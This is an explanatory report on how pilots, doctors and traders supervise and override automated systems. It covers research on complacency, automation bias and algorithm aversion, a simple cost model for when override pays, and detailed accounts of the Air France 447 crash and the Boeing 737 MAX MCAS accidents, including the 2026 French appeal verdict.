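# Automation and professional judgment in aviation, medical diagnosis and financial markets: how human override is kept working

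## What human override requires, and how automation weakens it

Pilots, doctors and traders now share much of their work with automated systems. The system holds the aircraft on course, marks a suspicious patch on a scan or sends orders to an exchange, while the professional supervises it and is responsible for the result. This supervision is useful only if the professional can override the system, which means rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends or does. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of supervision for decades, at first mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms. They noticed early on that the more reliably a system works, the less ready its supervisor tends to be when it fails, and this problem persists.

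An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading or altitude, or to follow a stored route, while autothrust sets the engine power. The crew choose the targets and modes. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the crew's role in its guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022). One pilot at a time is "flying", even when the autopilot is on, and the other monitors. Both compare the aircraft's actual path with the intended one, and the monitoring pilot intervenes if the flying pilot does not correct a deviation. Both must be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any moment.

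A diagnostic AI looks for signs of disease in images or video. During a colonoscopy it can draw a box around a possible polyp on the live video, and in breast screening it can mark an area of a mammogram or give the whole image a risk score. Its output is usually advisory, and the doctor makes the decision. The doctor is supposed to examine the image too, weigh the AI's output against everything else known about the patient, and reject both false alarms and false all-clears. Feedback is slower than in a cockpit, since a cancer that both doctor and AI miss may go undetected for years.

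A trading algorithm determines the timing, price and quantity of orders and sends them itself, often far too fast for a person to approve each one. Traders and risk managers instead set limits beforehand, monitor the orders and the resulting positions, and stop the program when it goes wrong. Other financial decisions are slow enough for a person to review individually. An analyst who adjusts a model's earnings forecast, or a loan officer who departs from a credit score, is in much the same position as the doctor.

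### Five conditions

A human override works only if the person notices the automation's error, understands it, and has the skill to do better, enough time to act, and a working control.

Noticing depends on the person's attention or on an alarm. Understanding takes more, because the person has to know the system's current goal and what it will do next. *Flight guidance system*, a US certification rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the cockpit to display the autopilot's current mode and any mode armed to take over later. The position of a selector switch is not a sufficient indication under the rule. A switch shows what the pilot selected, which may differ from what the system is doing.

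To meet the skill condition, a supervisor has to do better than the machine in the cases where the machine is wrong, and general competence does not guarantee that. Skill can also fade. A Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI, after doctors had used AI routinely, gives concrete reason to worry about this in medicine.

The time available for a person to override a system ranges from fractions of a second in a market to minutes or days in a clinic. The hardest moment is often the handover, when the system stops acting and a person must take control, as the pilots of Air France 447 had to do without any preparation. The autopilot rule requires that a malfunction create no hazardous deviation in the flight path if the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time", so the autopilot's safety case depends on an assumption about how quickly the pilot will respond.

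The same rule requires a quick-disconnect for the autopilot on both control wheels and another for autothrust on the thrust levers. A distinct light and sound must warn each pilot when the autopilot has disengaged, and a pilot who pushes against the autopilot without disconnecting it must not create a hazard. The counterpart in trading is a kill switch, which immediately stops a trading system from sending orders. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, spent 45 minutes without a way to stop its own system.

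### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why automation weakens these conditions is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

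Taking over requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator can change the setting of a process with few movements, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice. He will also have trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an unsteady output could come from a fault in the process or from his own poor control. He needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong when he takes over.

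Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Losing a professional ability by relying on a system that does the task is usually called deskilling. Her worry about later generations is slightly different, because they would never acquire the ability.

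Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and that knowledge lasts only for a shift. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. A supervisor called in by an alarm has not had that time, so he can either act quickly on very little information or spend some minutes checking first and act well.

Override also requires someone to monitor the automated system. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can do this monitoring, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift until it no longer can. And if a computer has the job because it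 decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

She recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable and a failure would cost too much, nobody should build the plant. In other cases, operators need practice, either through a period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

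Bainbridge based her argument on a few earlier studies and collected no data herself. Her claim that unused skills decay is easier to accept than her claim about monitoring. Airlines and hospitals can test for skill decay, and the FAA now treats it as established for hand-flying, but the claim about monitoring had to be tested by experiment.

### Attention: complacency and automation bias

Accident investigators had long used "complacency" to describe crews who failed to check their instruments, without agreeing on how to measure it. Here it means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. Thackray and Touchstone tried to produce complacency in an early laboratory study, but did not succeed. They gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Participants responded slowly to the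 first failure and faster to the second, whereas growing complacency would have made them slower.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that the earlier task had been too simple because participants had only one thing to watch. They had 40 people work on a computer-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Each person did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The person had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

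The experimenters varied how reliable the routine was and whether its reliability stayed constant. According to Prinzel (2002), *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, the routine dealt with 87.5% of malfunctions (14 in 16) throughout for one group and 56.25% (9 in 16) for another. For the remaining participants, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

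After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing in reliability. How reliable the routine was mattered much less. People with a consistently poor routine, which missed nearly half of all malfunctions, did no better at catching its failures than people with a consistently good one. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the two manual tasks so that people only had to monitor, detection was very efficient in every condition.

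That last result fits poorly with Bainbridge's half hour, but the sessions were short, and even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, so there was usually something to find. The experiment therefore traces the problem to competition for attention, because people with other work to do stop attending to whatever seems to be taking care of itself. The effect is probably stronger in a real cockpit, where an airline pilot may go years without a comparable failure. In a follow-up, the same researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where it was hard to overlook, and people with a steadily reliable routine still missed its failures.

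Automation bias, a related problem, means giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, as an example of omission. The car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The paper's account of the British Post Office scandal fits the definition of commission. Managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite considerable contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

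A doctor who looks only at the areas an AI has marked risks omission errors, while a doctor who removes every growth it marks risks commission errors. Looking more closely at the unmarked parts of the image would help the first doctor but do little for the second.

In a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They traced both problems to how people allocate attention. If they are right, urging supervisors to be more careful will achieve little, and it would be better to change what else they have to do and how often the system gives them a reason to look.

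### The opposite mistake

People also reject a system's advice even where following it would give better results. This is called algorithm aversion, a term that comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, each participant saw the model's results on 15 applicants, their own results, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten estimates that came within five percentiles of the truth.

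The model forecast better than the human in all five studies, but seeing it forecast made people less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Their participants were students and online workers, with no professional skill to protect. Their paper has less evidence on professionals, but it cites an older experiment in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point to the ordinary reliance on algorithms for search, travel, dating and investment, and find that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice. One difference partly reconciles the two results: people in the 2015 studies turned away from the algorithm after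 seeing it err. A supervisor may therefore trust an automated system too much for years, then too little after one visible mistake.

### When override pays

People both miss machine errors and spoil correct machine outputs, so giving them the power to override can lower or raise the number of errors. The effect depends on three probabilities: p, the chance that the machine is wrong in a given case; d, the chance that the person corrects it when it is wrong; and f, the chance that the person spoils a correct output.

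Without a supervisor the error rate is p. With one, the errors that remain are the machine errors nobody corrected, p × (1 − d), plus the new errors the person introduced, (1 − p) × f. Suppose for now that all errors cost the same. The supervisor then improves matters only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a machine error, and the right side is the share in which the person makes a correct output wrong. For example, suppose a supervisor corrects half of a machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. This person oversees two machines, one wrong in 5% of cases and the other in 1%.

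| Per 10,000 cases | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the person corrects | 250 | 50 |
| Correct outputs the person spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Errors that remain | 440 | 248 |

With the weaker machine, the supervisor lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.4%. With the better machine, the same supervisor, with the same ability, raises it from 1% to about 2.5%, because only about one in five of the interventions that change the outcome improves it. This supervisor lowers the error rate only when the machine is wrong in more than about 3.8% of cases. Doctors see the same pattern when screening for rare diseases, where most positive results from a decent test are false.

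Errors rarely cost the same, however. If a machine error left standing costs M and a spoiled correct output costs S, the condition becomes

p × d × M > (1 − p) × f × S

With the better machine, override is worthwhile once an uncorrected machine error does about four times as much harm as a needless intervention. In a cockpit the ratio can be far higher. Disconnecting a healthy autopilot gives a competent pilot some extra work, while leaving a faulty one engaged can destroy the aircraft, so override is worth keeping even where the automation almost never fails. Similarly, stopping a trading program for no reason loses some minutes of business, while failing to stop a faulty one could bankrupt the firm. In screening, the harm depends on which kind of machine result the doctor overrules. A doctor who overrules a correct alarm dismisses a real cancer, which is as bad as any error the machine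 could make, whereas one who overrules a correct all-clear sends a healthy patient for more tests. The two kinds of override therefore need separate values of f and separate estimates of harm.

The formula also treats d and f as fixed, but research on attention and aversion suggests that they change. Complacency lowers d, and with the weaker machine, a supervisor who spoils 2% of correct outputs has to catch at least 38% of the machine's errors to break even. Aversion raises f, and if d is 50%, the benefit disappears once f passes 2.6%. Estimating d from a professional's general accuracy can also make it too high, because a blurred image that misleads the machine may mislead the doctor too.

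A supervisor can improve the odds by choosing when to step in. Even if p averages 1%, it may be much higher when a sensor has iced over or a patient is unlike those in the training data. The FAA asks airlines to teach pilots "reasonableness checks", in which they compare an automated result with whatever else they know and intervene when the two conflict. Someone who overrides only then will leave most correct outputs alone. The check depends on knowing roughly, without the machine's help, what the answer should be, and Bainbridge expected automation to erode that knowledge.

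## Air France 447: pilots handed control without preparation

Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, over the Atlantic, the Airbus A330's autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board. Search teams did not recover the flight recorders, which lay at a depth of 3,900 metres, until May 2011. Data from the recorders underlie the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. The sensor fault that set off the accident lasted about a minute and left the engines and flight controls working, so how the crew took over from the automation matters most.

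### From disconnection to stall

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2 h 02 (all times are UTC). The 32-year-old copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type. The monitoring pilot, in the captain's seat, had more than five times as many hours on the type. The captain had only implicitly made the less experienced man his replacement and had left no instructions for crossing the belt of tropical storms ahead.

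Airliners measure airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the further the pressure in the tube rises above that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes. In some high clouds, ice crystals collect in a tube faster than its heater can melt them, and the displayed speed drops sharply although the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

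At 2 h 10 min 05 the measured speeds began to differ from each other. The autopilot disconnected, autothrust followed, and the flight control computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, becomes too large, the airflow breaks away from the wing and it stalls, losing lift. Normal law limits this angle, so an A330 will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law the aircraft can stall, and the pilot gets only a warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a chirping sound.

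The pilot flying took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected with large stick movements, under a flight control law that made the roll response unfamiliar. He also pulled the nose up, from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot said that they had lost the airspeed readings, and a little later he told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

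At 2 h 10 min 51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again. According to an earlier summary, the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection, following mainly nose-up inputs. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and angles at which an aircraft can fly under control. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. The captain came back at 2 h 11 min 42. Soon afterwards the aircraft was dropping through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute, with the engines near full power and an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

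The BEA also simulated the first 50 seconds with no input from the pilot flying. The aircraft rolled slowly, but its pitch and height hardly changed, so doing almost nothing during that time would have been safer than what he did.

### Startle at the handover

The pilots noticed at once that something was wrong, but the signs they noticed did not identify the fault. An alarm and a warning light signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, while the falling speeds appeared only as figures on a display. The BEA considered the crew's surprise normal for anyone in their position. Events in cruise usually develop slowly, and both men had been busy with the weather ahead. The pilot flying had been worried about it for some time and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the clouds.

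The BEA attributes the violence of his first pull to startle, made worse by a lack of practice at high altitude. A blocked probe also upsets the altitude calculation. His display had dropped by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height that the aircraft had never lost. It is harder to explain why he kept the nose up afterwards. He may have been preoccupied with controlling the roll, or he may have been half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted. The BEA also mentions that he may have been drawn towards clear sky, since the aircraft was flying at the edge of the cloud layer.

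The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of the same fault, unreliable airspeed in cruise, on the A330 and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected in every case. None of the crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which starts with memorized steps to switch off the automation and then set a pitch and thrust known to be safe. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. All the crews still stayed within the flight envelope and, apart from five deliberate descents, kept their altitude to within about 1,000 feet.

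A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003 came closer to the Air France accident. When the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and repeated stall warnings followed. The pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A startled crew seems able to cope without knowing what has gone wrong if it holds the aircraft steady, or at least responds to the stall warning. The memorised actions are meant to keep the aircraft safe while the pilots work out what has happened, so that they don't face Bainbridge's choice between acting fast and checking first.

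### Why nobody recognised the stall

The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. A stall warning had also sounded twice soon after the autopilot disconnected, for less than a second each time, and the monitoring pilot had asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning. The BEA's reconstruction shows that those first two warnings should have lasted longer. The warning's threshold depends on speed, and because all three probes were iced, the computers were probably using a threshold meant for much slower flight.

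Crews in similar incidents had noticed the stall warning as well, and many tended to think it did not fit their situation. The BEA also cites research suggesting that people under a heavy visual workload may disregard a rare alarm that conflicts with what they see.

Later the stall warning became misleading. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers discard their readings when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. Without those readings there is no stall warning. The measured speeds fell below that limit just after the captain arrived, and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying eventually lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

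A330 pilots also had some reason to believe that their aircraft could not stall, because in normal law, the default flight-control mode, it can't. A pilot in that mode can apply full thrust and hold the stick back, and the protection will prevent a stall. The pilot flying did much the same, which suggests that he expected the protection to still be active, although his colleague had read out the change to alternate law. This is an inference, since neither man mentioned a stall.

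Their displays would have done little to correct the belief. They did not show the angle of attack, and the mark for the stall warning speed disappears from the speed scale when the flight control computers reject the speed data. An arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead indicated acceleration at about the time the warning began. The pilot flying may therefore have feared he was going too fast, and raising the nose would have slowed the aircraft.

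### The flight director's advice

The flight director is the display most directly relevant to override. It adds two crossbars to each pilot's main screen, a vertical one for roll and a horizontal one for pitch. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the path the guidance computers calculated. Crews leave the flight director on for most of a flight, whether or not the autopilot is engaged, so a pilot flying by hand is used to steering towards the bars.

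The bars vanish when the computers reject two of the three sources of speed data, but the flight director itself stays switched on. Once two sources are valid again, the bars return without any action by the crew. After a failure like this one, they can return in a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent, whatever the crew had selected before. The BEA worked out what they showed during the accident:

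| Time | Aircraft and crew | Flight director bars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 10 min 05 | Autopilot disconnects; pilot flying pulls the nose up | Level cruise, until the bars vanish three seconds later |
| 2 h 10 min 26 to 36 | Monitoring pilot asks for a descent; pilot flying lowers the nose somewhat | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2 h 10 min 47 to 2 h 11 min 40 | Stall warning from 2 h 10 min 51; full thrust and more nose-up inputs | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
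| 2 h 11 min 42 | Captain returns; stall warning stops soon afterwards | None |
| 2 h 12 min 52 to 58 | Aircraft still stalled; stall warning sounds again | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

Nobody on board had chosen either rate of climb. The mode normally starts from the aircraft's vertical speed when it engages, so both targets were most likely the result of the pilot's error. With a climb as the target, the bars also keep indicating nose-up once the aircraft starts to sink.

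The flight director cannot explain the whole accident. The pilot flying pulled back and started the climb as its bars were disappearing, and he was lowering the nose when they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The flight director more plausibly influenced him from 2 h 10 min 47. For the next 53 seconds, which included most of the continuous stall warning, the bars indicated a climb and he kept pulling back. He pulled back again when the bars returned for six seconds at 2 h 12 min 52, but the stall warning had also restarted and could have prompted him.

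The pilot probably followed the flight director bars, but this can't be proved because no recorder shows where a pilot is looking. The BEA listed the bars among the things that may have convinced the crew that their actions were right. If he did follow them, he made a commission error while a correct stall warning was sounding.

He could have checked the basis of that advice at the top of the same screen, which shows the active mode. A rate of climb there that nobody had selected would have been a reason to distrust the bars. The operating manual told crews to disconnect any automatic system that did not behave as they expected, and the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight director. Neither pilot switched it off, and the records suggest that none of the 13 earlier crews had either.

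Air France's paperwork made it easier for pilots to miss the instruction to switch off the automation. The airline had split Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre and a longer checklist. A crew that thought the flight was not in danger could skip the manoeuvre and go straight to the checklist, which did not repeat the instruction.

### What training had left out

The copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, according to the BEA's 2011 summary. Both had flown an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the previous training season, but not at cruising altitude. The captain's record included a 1997 simulator session that covered flight at 35,000 feet and another, on an older Airbus, that included a stall at 33,000 feet, but he was resting when the autopilot disconnected.

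Manual flying practice at low altitude is a poor substitute for practice in cruise. In cruise, only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack separate normal flight from the stall warning, so a control input that would be harmless near the ground can trigger the warning. Regular flights did not provide this practice either, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise. "Deskilling" does not quite describe these copilots, because they had never practised flying manually at cruise altitude. A later experiment tested how well airline pilots retain skills they have learned.

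The BEA found similar weaknesses in how pilots practised stalls. They flew the exercises at low altitude and expected the warning. In simulator sessions more generally, they often knew in advance which failures they would face. Pilots in such sessions practise responding to a problem they have already identified, whereas the crew of flight 447 were startled and first had to work out what the problem was.

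The trade publication AVweb notes in *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* that the BEA faulted the pilots' actions but found that their training met the regulations. The aircraft's safety case, like the later one for the Boeing 737 MAX, assumed that a crew would recognise the fault and respond correctly, but the training rules did not ensure that they could.

The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects from flight recorders to search and rescue. On training, it wanted regular, compulsory exercises in manual handling and in recovery from a stall, including at high altitude. It also asked for simulator scenarios that surprise the crew. On cockpit design, it asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review how the flight director's bars reappear after a failure, and whether the crew should have to switch them on again. It wanted the bars to disappear, or to show appropriate orders,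 once the stall warning sounds. It also called for a review of how that warning works at very low measured speeds, and asked regulators to consider a direct display of the angle of attack.

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the limits of training, the proposals for the flight director offer more protection than training against a repeat of the commission error, because a pilot cannot follow wrong advice that the display no longer shows. Pilots still need training for the rest of the task of flying the aircraft.

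### The dispute over responsibility

The BEA does not assign blame. The French courts considered that question separately and reached different answers. Investigating judges dropped the charges against Airbus and Air France in 2019, a chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal sent the companies to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

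Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped at that trial but then appealed, as Arab News reported in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). After a second trial lasting two months, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

The companies argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), rejects this argument on the evidence in the file. It lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and holds that each contributed to the deaths, indirectly but with certainty.

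Two of the four findings against Airbus concern warnings about the probes. The first is that Airbus rated the fault "major" when it should have rated it "hazardous". In the court's view, the lower rating kept EASA from issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, and kept the aircraft from being grounded. The second is that Airbus was slow to tell airlines what it knew, which delayed decisions on training. The other two findings are that, after the first incidents involving all three probes, Airbus failed to add a cockpit message that would explain the origin of the fault within seconds, and that it had not introduced its later stall recovery procedure before the accident.

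Air France's training for this situation was missing or unsuitable, and the airline made too little use of its own crews' experience. Its crews had reported repeated probe icing in 2008 and 2009. The court found that the airline handled those reports badly and never gave pilots the information they needed.

These findings are not equally persuasive. The monitoring pilot noticed the loss of speed data within seconds but did not connect it with the procedure, and a clear message might have helped him do so. A stall recovery procedure, however, helps only a crew that knows the aircraft has stalled. The court cites expert evidence that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but by then nobody in the cockpit had identified the stall.

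The finding about the rating does not settle how much responsibility the regulator bore, as it was not on trial. According to AVweb's account of the BEA report, EASA had analysed the icing incidents itself, confirmed the fault's severity, and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

The crews in the 13 earlier incidents survived without better training, which supports the companies' claim that this crew's inputs made the difference. But none of those crews appears to have applied the right procedure either, so the weakness in preparation went well beyond two pilots. The pilot flying stalled the aircraft, and the manufacturer and the airline had largely determined what he knew and had practised before he had to fly it by hand.

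Both companies said on the day of the verdict that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus objected in its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also said that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice". Lawyers warned that further appeals could take years. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible if the Court of Cassation found fault with the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

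## The Boeing 737 MAX: why pilots did not stop an automatic system in time

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, an automatic system kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading while the pilots were flying by hand. On Air France 447, by contrast, the automation had stopped and left two startled pilots to fly. Both MAX aircraft had switches that could stop the system. The Lion Air crew never used them, and the Ethiopian crew used them before they had reversed its nose-down adjustments.

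### How MCAS worked

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control software. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter this, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

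MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the control column, which moves the elevators at the stabiliser's rear edge. The stabiliser's angle sets the trim, the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls the column. If the stabiliser is too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull continuously to stay level.

In its original form MCAS worked like this:

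1. It could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps (the wing surfaces that extend for take-off and landing) fully retracted.
2. It took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and did not compare them.
3. If the reading exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
4. When the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
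5. If a pilot used the electric trim switches, it stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, it started again.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the fourth step never happened and the fifth could repeat indefinitely. The pilots had four controls to work with.

| Control | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raises the nose with the elevators | Leaves the stabiliser where it is, so the pilot must keep pulling |
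| Electric trim switches, on the control wheel | Interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back | MCAS can restart after five seconds |
| Cutout switches, between the pilots | Disconnect the trim motor, so MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser | Disable the electric trim switches too |
| Manual trim wheel | Moves the stabiliser by hand | Slow, and very heavy at high speed |

The cutout switches were the nearest thing to a kill switch, but they also disabled the pilots' own powered trim. A crew therefore had to bring the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches before cutting the power.

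### Lion Air: correcting each input but not stopping the system

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off until the end of the flight. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down once the flaps were up, and the crew trimmed it back. After this had happened several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to cutout again, and the crew used the manual wheel to trim for the rest of the flight.

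That captain cannot have known what MCAS was. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that Boeing had left it out of the MAX manuals and training because it meant the system to be unnoticeable and expected pilots to treat any failure as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar problem. That approach eventually worked on this flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. The NTSB does not mention any report of the trim problem.

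The crew of flight 610 met the same fault on the next flight. They were unsure of their instruments, and the first officer asked a controller to confirm their altitude and later their speed. They countered the first two MCAS inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed and pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew trimmed back each time, though only partly in the last few, and never set the switches to cutout.

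These pilots noticed every error and for several minutes corrected it well enough to keep flying. They lacked an explanation linking the separate inputs to one system they could turn off. Their corrections could seem to work, because the movement stopped whenever they pressed the trim switches. Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

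The previous crew also did not know about MCAS, yet they landed safely, so it is hard to attribute the crash to ignorance of the system alone. Still, that captain had to diagnose the problem by experiment during the flight. With a description of the five-second restart, the next crew would have known what to look for.

### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, too early

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reproduces the bulletin, which described the repeated nose-down trim and the five-second restart. Boeing told crews to follow the existing runaway stabiliser checklist and use both cutout switches. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, adding that the switches should stay in cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines revised its manuals the same day.

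The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the six-minute flight almost second by second.

Just after lift-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it was also using the false data. It lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that was far too high, and disconnected after 32 seconds. By then the crew were retracting the flaps, so both conditions for MCAS were about to be met.

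Four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force but used the electric trim for only two seconds. MCAS then acted a second time. He used the electric trim again, this time for nine seconds, which brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units. While he was still trimming, the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They cut power to the electric trim about 38 seconds after MCAS had first acted. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

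The override had worked, but it had left the stabiliser stuck in a bad position. The captain's nine seconds of trim had undone the second MCAS input and almost none of the first. At the rate he was moving the stabiliser, about eleven more seconds of trim would have returned it to its position before MCAS intervened.

For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The captain asked the first officer to try the manual wheel, and within seconds he replied that it was not working. The wheel was heavy because pulling on the column increases the load on the tail, which makes the stabiliser harder to move. The load also rises with speed, and the aircraft was flying at about 340 knots. According to Aviation Week, citing the Ethiopian interim report, Boeing estimated that the wheel needed a force of 42 to 53 pounds, and the investigators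 estimated that 40 turns would have been necessary. In the investigators' simulator trials, the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with this much trim error.

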